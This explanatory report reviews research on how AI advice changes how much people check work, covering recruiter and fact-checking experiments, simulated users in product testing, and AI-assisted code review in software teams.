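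Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, judging only whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a math test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice. On the other 32, he recorded how many seconds recruiters spent and how often they clicked to open a section of the résumé.

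Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on a résumé. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more, and those with the 85% AI about 1.4 seconds less. The 1.4-second difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a reduction in time of up to about a quarter. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that good AI reduces checking. Its clearest result is that a mediocre AI made recruiters spend longer on each résumé than no AI did.

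Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the figures in Dell'Acqua's paper that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua emphasizes a difference on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it, and that difference is on the border of statistical significance. Ethan Mollick describes the results differently in his book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes. He writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and decided worse than those with low-quality AI or none.

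Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters lowered that to 74% by overruling it, so they would have done better if they had been less attentive. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more confident in the difference in time. He notes that the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" in the past and the other just "well", so recruiters may have been responding to the wording and not to the accuracy figures.

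His criticism is fair, and it implies that the lost attention made little difference. A résumé is a poor guide to how someone would do on a math test, so ten more seconds reading it could not help much. The empirical check here would have been the math test itself, which recruiters could not order.

### Less effort at little cost in fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and annotators' existing labels served as the ground truth. In August 2026 the researchers added estimates for a newer AI model.

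In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. With each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20. They saw the right answer after each statement. The researchers measured effort by the time participants took, whether they clicked the link, and whether they said they had used an outside source.

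Participants took about 40% less time when GPT-4o rated a statement 100% likely to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. To measure how much effort people would make without the AI, the researchers ran a second experiment that September with about 2,000 new participants. Showing them the AI's probability reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which they reported using an outside source from 69% to 63%. The time fell most when the AI was confident, by 7 seconds for probabilities above 75% compared with only 1 second for those between 25% and 75%.

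Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they had found out for themselves. The drop in effort lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Counting only the 35-cent reward, participants lost about a thirtieth of a cent per statement and saved almost four seconds. The accuracy loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI confidently called false. On those, participants gave up about one cent to save 4.4 seconds, or nearly $8 an hour, so it is less clear that the time saved was worth the lost reward.

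These figures come closer than the others to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because they allow a comparison of the effort saved with the accuracy lost. They depend on the three measures capturing every way the AI changed participants' effort. If people opened the same sources for the same length of time but read them less critically, as some of the Berlin participants seem to have done, the estimate would not include that drop in effort.

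Participants checked less because of the AI, but they still gave its answers too little weight, mainly because they were too confident in their own findings. Whenever the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by agreeing with it. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. A fall in checking is therefore poor evidence that people trust an AI too much.

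People were most useful when the AI was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, so that its answer was no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. The researchers therefore designed a policy in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, and compared it with the alternatives:

| Who decides | Correct answers | Average human time per statement |
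|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy was more accurate than showing people every AI probability, and it used less than half as much human time. Checking less helped because it removed human effort from cases where people were making the answers worse.

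Hiding information brought no clear benefit in the fact-checking experiment, although Dell'Acqua's model suggests that a less informative AI might keep people alert. Participants who saw only one of three probabilities, for "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", were right 72.5% of the time, almost the same as those who saw the exact probability.

GPT-4o is an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol's answers matched the labels 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send people only 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than leaving everything to Sol. If people saw all of Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These predictions involved no new participants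 and assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

Sol may have been more accurate than this. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 the label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. When an AI is this accurate, many of its apparent errors can be faults in the labels, and finding out which ones takes further checking.

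An organization that lets an AI decide the cases it is confident about also needs to know how often that confidence is justified. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI's answers using statements with known labels, and note that a designer can recalibrate as the mix of cases slowly changes. Recalibrating requires new cases with known answers, including some that the AI is confident about.

### From one person's seconds to a team's budget

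Evidence from ordinary work is mostly self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. Such answers are hard to verify. Even in the first fact-checking experiment, where participants had just judged the statement they were asked about, they said they had used an outside source for 64% of statements but clicked the Google link for only 36%. Some must have searched in other ways, and some may have exaggerated.

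Neither the survey nor the experiments with machine advice measured whether people commission new evidence. The Berlin students could click on existing readings, and the fact-checkers could look up an existing page. Aycinena and colleagues made their students pay for evidence, but the free information was more colored balls, not a machine's verdict.

Some of this behavior probably carries over to managers, who also have to read a verdict and decide how thoroughly to check it. They may be less likely to order a user test when the AI is confident, and may drop the most laborious part of a check first. Deciding as a group may not prevent this, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

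The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to organizations. Skipping a search saved a fact-checker a few seconds, while cancelling a user test saves a manager two weeks, so the manager has a stronger temptation to skip the check. On the other hand, a company can require a test before launch, and no participant faced such a rule. Teams also make one decision for many cases, so a manager who hears that a tool is right 86% of the time may cut the testing budget for every page, including those on which the tool is unsure and a test would be most useful.

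The participants also had better information than most teams do. The recruiters knew their AI's accuracy from the start, and the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, whether or not they had looked anything up. Teams often get no such feedback on pages they launch untested. The fact-checkers also lost their bonus when they made a mistake, whereas skipping a user test can harm people other than those who chose to skip it.

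A more direct experiment would give product teams a real budget, provide AI review to a random half of them, and count how many user tests each team buys.

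## Simulated users and user testing in product design

Simulated users, which vendors also call "synthetic users", are language models prompted to answer or act as members of a target group, such as shoppers on a tight budget. Product teams can now buy access to them, send hundreds through a new checkout page in an afternoon, and get back recordings, purchase rates and comments, as they would from a test with real shoppers. This looks much more like a user test than an AI reviewer's verdict does, but it is still an AI review and not an empirical check, because no real person has tried to pay.

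### How a simulated user test works

*UXAgent* (2025) describes a research system of the same name that simulates user tests of websites. The researcher writes one example persona (a short description of a person) and chooses the mix of incomes, genders or other traits. A language model then writes as many more personas as she needs. Each simulated user gets a persona and a task, such as buying a jacket, and opens the website in an ordinary browser.

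Software reduces the page's code to its visible text, buttons and form fields. The model reads this, plans a step, and chooses an action such as clicking, typing, going back or leaving. It then reads the resulting page and repeats the cycle until it finishes the task or gives up. A slower parallel process adds general reflections and stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Afterwards the researcher can watch a replay, read the model's recorded reasoning, and interview the simulated user in a chat window.

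In a demonstration of UXAgent, 60 simulated users tried to buy a jacket from a test shop, and 45 of them bought something. They took about nine steps on average, at roughly eight seconds each, so a typical session lasted just over a minute. Because UXAgent removes the page's styling, its simulated users could not have noticed a button too pale to read. Other systems also give the model a screenshot of the page.

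In AI inspection, by contrast, a model checks screenshots against a list of design rules and identifies where the design breaks them, as Baymard's tool does with its 346 guidelines. An inspection of a checkout page might find that the postcode field lacks an example. In a simulated user test, 12 of 60 simulated users might give up at that field. The second result is a prediction, but it looks like a measurement of behavior, so a manager could easily give it more weight.

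### Inspection as an earlier substitute for user tests

Teams had a cheap alternative to user testing long before language models. In the 1990s, Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich developed heuristic evaluation, in which experts check a design against a short list of general rules, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) reports that in one of the original studies, single evaluators found 20% to 50% of an interface's problems, while five together found 55% to 90%. This led to the common advice to use three to five evaluators. By comparison, a user test with five participants can cost $10,000 to $50,000.

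Researchers soon compared inspection with user testing. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) name a study by Jeffries and colleagues as one of the first comparisons. That study compared user testing with heuristic evaluation, written guidelines and step-by-step walkthroughs. Many similar studies followed, looking for the most cost-effective method. Inspection and user testing are both still among the most widely used ways to evaluate usability. Cheap inspection therefore did not eliminate user testing, but this does not show how many user tests it replaced.

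AI has now made the inspection itself cheap. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots of eight tasks in two phone apps, one for renting an apartment and one for learning a language. They also paid ten freelance experts $30 each to inspect the apps, with five assigned to each app. GPT-4 found 73% of the known problems in the rental app and 77% in the language app, while each group of five experts together found 57% and 63%. On average, a single expert found less than a fifth. The experts found fewer problems as they went through the tasks, while GPT-4's performance stayed steady.

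GPT-4 also raised 95 points that the researchers judged not to be problems, about a third of its total, compared with 9 from the experts. In some of these false alarms, GPT-4 criticized the phone's own Wi-Fi icon. The prompt required at least two problems under every rule, which may have encouraged false alarms. Of the 14 most serious problems, GPT-4 found 9 and the experts found 10.

These percentages do not show how many of the users' problems each method would catch. The researchers compiled their list of known problems from what GPT-4, the experts and five research assistants reported, so it left out any problem that all of them missed. Nobody watched a real user try either app.

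Campos and colleagues compiled their list in a similar way, but their human inspectors outperformed the AI. Four experienced inspectors examined a prototype for monitoring sick children in hospital and together found 72 of 127 known defects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 55 and GPT-4o found 52. The two models missed more than half of the defects the inspectors found, but added 55 that no inspector had reported. Many of their false alarms concerned things a screenshot can't show, such as whether the app responds after a click. All four inspectors had a doctorate in computer science or were studying for one, and one of them spent almost three hours on the inspection. This may be why they beat the AI when the $30 freelancers did not.

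A team deciding whether to test a page also needs to know how serious its problems are, and AI inspection seems less dependable at judging severity. Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o evaluate 30 websites three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether problems existed, but its severity ratings varied. *UXBench* (2026) proposes judging AI critiques by having an automated repair agent act on each one and measuring whether the interface improves.

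### Predicting where people click

In a first-click test, one of the simplest user tests, participants see a picture of a page and a task, such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, repeated 12 of these tests with OpenAI models in place of people. Various organizations had run the original tests for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in all.

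The models got the same instructions and images as the participants, plus a list of clickable elements to choose from, because they could not give accurate screen positions. In the main version, GPT-4.1 read a description of the whole group of participants and estimated how many of them would click each element. The simulated pattern of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks, but in 71% of tasks the element with the most simulated clicks also got the most real clicks.

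Real participants clicked an average of nine different elements per task, compared with about five in the simulation. GPT-4.1 usually assigned most of the clicks to a single element related in meaning to the task. It often left out elements that many people had clicked after misunderstanding a label. Designers run the test in large part to find these misunderstandings.

More detailed personas did not help. When GPT-4.1 played the participants one at a time, each with an individual profile, almost all of the simulated participants clicked the same element, and the pattern of clicks differed from that of real participants in 96% of tasks. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model at the time of the experiment, spread its clicks more widely but matched people no better. OpenAI's later models, including the GPT-5.6 Sol used in the fact-checking study, may do better. Kuric and colleagues are skeptical,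 because they think the errors come from how language models rely on word associations.

The 53% figure is a poor guide to how many design decisions would go wrong, because the original tests averaged 286 participants, enough to detect fairly small differences statistically. The 71% figure is closer to what a designer would act on, and it means that the simulation picked the wrong favorite in more than a quarter of tasks. A real test with ten people would sometimes pick the wrong favorite too, and the study does not show whether that would happen more or less often than with the simulation.

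Kuric and his coauthors work at UXtweak, which runs the platform that hosted the original tests and sells access to real participants. Their paper declares no competing interests. Their data are still more realistic than most, because they come from tests that organizations had already run for their own reasons.

Simulated users can also be too capable. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) compares how a language model and people work through an app screen by screen, judging whether a user would know what to do next. The model was excellent at navigating the apps but did not fully reproduce how people behaved, partly because it had access to every earlier screen and action, which people had trouble remembering. A simulated shopper with perfect memory would not reveal that a checkout page requires customers to remember a discount code from two screens earlier.

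### Predicting the result of a sales test

Kuric and colleagues conclude that models that cannot predict a single click cannot be relied on for more complex behavior. The best evidence against this comes from the e-commerce company Shopify. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 online shops that had each compared two visual designs on real visitors and measured how often people put something in their cart. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash browsed the designs in a live browser.

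For 77% of shops, the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would raise or lower the rate, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.55 (1 would be perfect). Each simulation took about five minutes, while a real comparison often takes weeks.

Li and colleagues based the simulated shoppers on each shop's own visitor records. Software sorted past visits into five groups by features such as their length, the number of products viewed and the amount spent. A language model then wrote shopper profiles for each group, with traits such as sensitivity to price. The researchers also tried leaving out parts of the system:

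| Version of the simulation | Direction of change predicted correctly | Correlation with the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 77% | 0.55 |
| Page text only, no screenshots | 70% | 0.49 |
| No shopper profiles | 44% | 0.02 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 42% | 0.00 |

Without the shopper profiles, the simulation did no better than guessing. Writing those profiles requires visitor records, which an established shop has but a new product lacks. The 50 cases were also relatively favorable, because the researchers chose shops with plenty of traffic and substantial design changes, and excluded those where promotions or price changes could have distorted the result. The researchers work for Shopify, which stands to gain if merchants trust its simulations.

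Simulations predicted the direction correctly 67% of the time with 50 simulated shoppers per shop and 73% with 300, but improved little more with 700. Adding shoppers reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot correct mistakes that come from the model they all share. A manager who compares a simulation of 600 shoppers with a user test of five may therefore overestimate how much more they can learn from the simulation.

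A simulation this accurate would be useful in the launch example, but it would not justify dropping the user test. Suppose the simulation is right about 77% of the pages that work and 77% of those that don't. A favorable result would raise the probability that a page works from 0.6 to 0.83, and a user test would still be worth about 17, slightly more than its price of 15. After an unfavorable result, the test would be worth about 31. But with data from only 50 shops, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 87%. At 87%, a test would be worth only about 9 after a favorable result, so the team should skip it.

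### Simulated survey answers

Teams also use simulated users to find out what customers think, such as which group most wants a new feature. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from two large surveys, one on social attitudes in the United States and one on values in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

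Each model received facts about a respondent, such as age, sex and education, and predicted that person's answer. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with that of a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. No model beat the table. On the US survey the best models tied with it, and on the international survey all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

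The models did much better on overall results. When the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the combined results for the US survey came close to the real distribution. But the models greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the simulated answers.

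A team using Sonnet 4.6 to find the group that felt most strongly about an issue would have chosen the wrong group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these mistakes would matter little, because the real groups were almost tied. Others would lead a team to design for a division that does not exist. On a question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated ones differed by 74 points.

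Richer information about each person reduces these errors. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each participant's answers to questions from the same US survey that Chen, Zhu and Zheng used:

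| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows how consistent people are with themselves, which is a realistic upper limit for a simulation. The best simulation closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the result from demographic facts and that limit. It still exaggerated the links between people's attitudes and their politics, but by less.

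This improvement did not extend to choices with money at stake. In five economic games, no simulation that relied on prompting alone predicted individual choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. A checkout page depends on what people do with their money, so this result may matter more to the shop than the survey results. The simulations also overstated the effects of experimental changes, typically about fivefold in the best version, although they ranked the five experiments' effects roughly correctly. A team relying on such a simulation might choose the better of two designs but badly overestimate the gain.

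Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Their method lets a company reuse interviews it has already done, but somebody still has to interview real people.

Older research is also mixed. Lewis and Sauro, in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, summarize 12 peer-reviewed papers and count 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. Simulated answers often correlated with real ones or matched some averages, but tended to vary too little. Only one of the papers was about product research, and many used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Sauro see the most promise in questions whose answers are already known and stable, where the model is mainly an easier way to search existing data.

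### Whether teams run fewer real tests

None of these studies measures whether simulated users displace real tests. They compare simulated results with real ones, but do not count how many tests a team ran, how many people it recruited or how much it spent before and after it adopted simulations. A simulation could displace many tests if it is accurate, or none if it is inaccurate and nobody trusts it.

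The closest evidence is an opinion survey, *The State of Synthetic Users*, for which the recruitment company User Interviews asked 150 researchers about simulated users in May 2026. Of these, 79% were concerned that stakeholders, such as the managers who act on research, would trust the output too much. Nearly 63% said their team had no guidance on using simulated users. Almost half described themselves as skeptical and wanting more evidence, and another 17% opposed using simulated users in their research.

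The respondents may not be typical, because they chose to take part after seeing the survey in a newsletter, on social media or in the company's product. Only 44% said they were at least somewhat familiar with simulated users, so many of the worries probably came from people who had never seen a manager act on a simulation. Researchers also have a personal interest in the answer, because their jobs may depend on demand for real studies. Although the survey is good evidence that researchers fear displacement, it is weak evidence that displacement is happening.

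Vendors and their partners promote simulated users partly on the time they save. Lewis and Sauro report that the consultancy EY used a system from the startup Aaru to reproduce a survey of 3,600 people about wealth. EY said this took one day instead of six months and that the results agreed closely with the original survey's. The research strategist Constantine Papas objected that the underlying models had already been trained on the survey's data, in which case the system was not predicting anything new.

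In this case, the simulation didn't replace a real survey, because one already existed. A company gets the advertised saving only if it runs the simulation and skips the survey. If it runs both, it pays for both, although the simulation may improve the survey's questions. A company that saves more of the advertised time is therefore probably giving up more real research.

Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Aaru sells simulations, and the survey company Qualtrics offers simulated respondents based on a model trained on millions of survey answers. EY promotes AI simulation to wealth managers. UserTesting, which owns User Interviews, and UXtweak both sell access to real participants. Lewis and Sauro publish through MeasuringU, a company that conducts user research.

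Recruitment companies' order records could help settle the question by showing whether customers who start using simulations recruit fewer people afterward than similar customers who don't. A study of these records would also need to count launches, because the share of pages tested can fall even when the number of tests does not.

### Uses that could add to real research

Simulated users do not displace user testing when they do work that no real participant would have done. One such use is the pilot, a trial run that exposes flaws in a test before the team spends money on participants. UXAgent recommends simulated users for this purpose and says they should not replace people. Five UX researchers studied data from the 60 simulated jacket buyers as if preparing a real test. They rated the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. One realized that the planned study recorded only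 the number of actions people took and should record what kind they were. Another said that such quick pilots could encourage people to revise their designs more often.

Kuric and colleagues object that a model which misjudges users will also misjudge whether they understand a question. This is reasonable, but a misleading pilot does limited harm if the real test goes ahead, since the real participants may expose the mistake. Li and colleagues suggest that a shop could similarly use their system to simulate many designs and then test the most promising ones on real visitors. They argue that merchants currently avoid bold redesigns because a failed test loses sales. If simulation made merchants more adventurous, they might run more real tests.

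Simulation is less convincing for hard-to-reach groups, such as the senior executives mentioned by the researchers User Interviews spoke to. A team that can't reach these people also has little way to check whether the simulated versions resemble them. Accuracy in one population may not carry over to another, as the lookup table's much larger lead on the international survey suggests. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of AI agents. Even a few real interviews would help, and statistical methods exist for combining them with simulated answers.

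Many small design decisions get no research, and even a moderately accurate simulation can help with these. In the launch example, a team that never runs user tests gains 20 per page on average. A free simulation that was right 77% of the time would raise this to 37, because the team would drop many of the pages that don't work. But a team that would otherwise have run the user test, for a net gain of 45, would gain 8 less per page by relying on the simulation instead.

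## Automated code review, human review and testing in software

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of how they check their work. Hosting services such as GitHub store each code change with its reviewers' names, their comments and the time they approved it. Researchers can use these records to compare the number of reviews before and after teams start using AI. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for user tests.

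### From pull request to production

Suppose a developer at the online shop changes how the checkout page calculates shipping. She opens a pull request, which shows the old and new code side by side. Within minutes an AI reviewer posts comments. Automated tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, often before a colleague starts reading the change. After reading it, the colleague approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions.

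After approval, the developer merges the change into the main codebase. In a staged release, the shop gives the new version to a small share of shoppers first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Production monitoring records errors, delays and completed orders for as long as the code is in use.

| Step | Does the software run? | What decides whether the change is right? |
|---|---|---|
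| AI review | Rarely | The model's judgment |
| Human review | Only if the reviewer tries it out | The reviewer's judgment |
| Automated tests | Yes, on prepared inputs | Expected results written by a person or an AI |
| Staged release | Yes, with some real users | What happens to those users |
| Production monitoring | Yes, with all users | What happens to all users |

Staged release and production monitoring are fully empirical checks because they observe software in service. Automated tests also observe running software, but their reliability depends on the expected results written into them. Human review is usually an opinion about code, so losing it does not directly reduce measurement, but it does leave more bugs to be found in later steps.

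### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers have become good enough that skipping some human reviews could be reasonable. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had noticed half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported afterwards.

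In its top five comments, the test's best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. It took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per pull request. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs missed by whatever review the project gave them. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of all bugs.

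These reviewers mostly read code rather than running it. Opus 5, for example, ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps. The AI reviewers did worse on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Such bugs were more common in two large private codebases at one company, where detection dropped by up to 25.5%. The test did not measure false alarms and could not include bugs that nobody had found.

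### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a company that sells a customer-support platform to other businesses, where the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, so its AI reviewers were mostly reviewing AI-written code and may have made some of the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

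Shares can be misleading when the total is growing this fast. Total volume rose 3.1-fold, and combining that with the reported shares gives a rough count for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
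| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Workload alone could explain this. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so if each had reviewed as many pull requests as before, human review would have covered about 43% of the total. It covered 68% because reviewers took on more, mainly by approving without comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while commented reviews stayed at about three a month. If every reviewer had commented on as many pull requests as before, the share with a written comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues observed.

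Growing trust in AI-written code explains the data less well. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the company set its target of doubling output, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

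Trust in AI *review* is harder to assess because AI reviewers covered most pull requests from all developers, leaving no good comparison group. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically on the basis of AI review. For those changes, company policy replaced human approval with AI review.

Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times nevertheless recovered, because a smaller share of changes received a written human review. Without AI reviewers, managers might have trained more human reviewers, accepted longer waits, or merged the same changes without review. The data cannot show which they would have done, so we cannot tell how many human reviews AI displaced.

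The available measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier overall, and He and colleagues found no clear sign that they spent a larger share of their time on bug fixes.

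This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the follow-up measure misses bugs that a colleague fixes, that surface after two weeks, or that need a fix in another repository. Both measures miss faults that customers put up with and nobody reports. The estimated increase in bug fixes per developer is less reassuring. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, it was 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, but He and colleagues could not tell which because they did not have the company's bug reports or release records.

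### Reviewers who approve more with experience

People may also review AI-written code less closely as they get used to it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Their data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest.

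Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first group and 42.4% in the last. In the last group, they also requested changes half as often, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code was 22% lower, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have begun approving changes by reflex after many uneventful reviews. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Or they may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog.

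The paper favors habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also raise approval rates and give reviewers less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the period.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that approval rose with experience but hardly at all with the date. If improvements in the agents were the cause, approval should have risen with the date. The result is weaker evidence against justified trust, because reviewers who learn from experience that an agent is reliable will also approve more over time. Experience and date are also hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer.

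The evidence on backlog is mixed. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a growing backlog. But this includes the time a pull request sat unread, so it does not measure how long reviewers spent reading. Longer waits also had no clear association with approval. General leniency is an unlikely cause, because the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

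The study did not measure code quality, so it is unclear whether these reviewers were complacent in the sense used in the laboratory experiments, where researchers knew which faults people should have caught. An experiment could test this by inserting known bugs into AI-written changes and recording whether experienced reviewers miss more of them than new reviewers do.

### Faster decisions without better reviews

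*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Each project began with human reviewers, then added language models that comment on code, and later AI agents that can also explore the project and run tools.

In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code before any AI to 6.0 days once they had agents. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. Review time did not change significantly in projects that had rushed to adopt the earlier language-model reviewers.

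Review quality did not improve, but the study's measure of quality gives little information about bugs. It counts warning signs in the review process, such as a decision that takes more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or a single reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Most kinds of review involving AI showed more warning signs than human-only reviews, mainly because of the single-reviewer sign, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and in more than half of those involving AI. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every pull request will always trigger this sign, however good its reviews are.

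The study found that when an agent started the review, it typically posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, after an agent had summarized a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project merged the change. The reviewer had not seen the bug occur, so could not have seen the fix work, and approved it based on how the code looked.

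Without a human review, a project may also lose a test that the reviewer would have asked for. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked for tests and asked why the author had made a change. These requests and questions made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code.

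Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. When an AI reviewer started a conversation, about 85% of the time it ended after the first comment. An organization that reports that AI reviews 84% of its changes may therefore have many reviews that nobody answered.

AI review alone may not be enough to get a change merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Poor AI feedback could be one reason for the gap. Another possible reason is that people tend to ignore pull requests they never intended to merge, leaving them with only AI reviews.

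Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a report in which Qodo, which sells AI review tools, says that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is switched on. At He and colleagues' company, the share without a written human comment rose from about 61%, when AI reviewed only a fifth of changes, to 79% by the end. Much of the share reported in such figures may therefore have existed before AI review was introduced.

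### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Automated tests could make up for less thorough review, and AI can write them in seconds. But every test needs an expected result, and an AI that infers that result from the code may repeat the code's mistakes.

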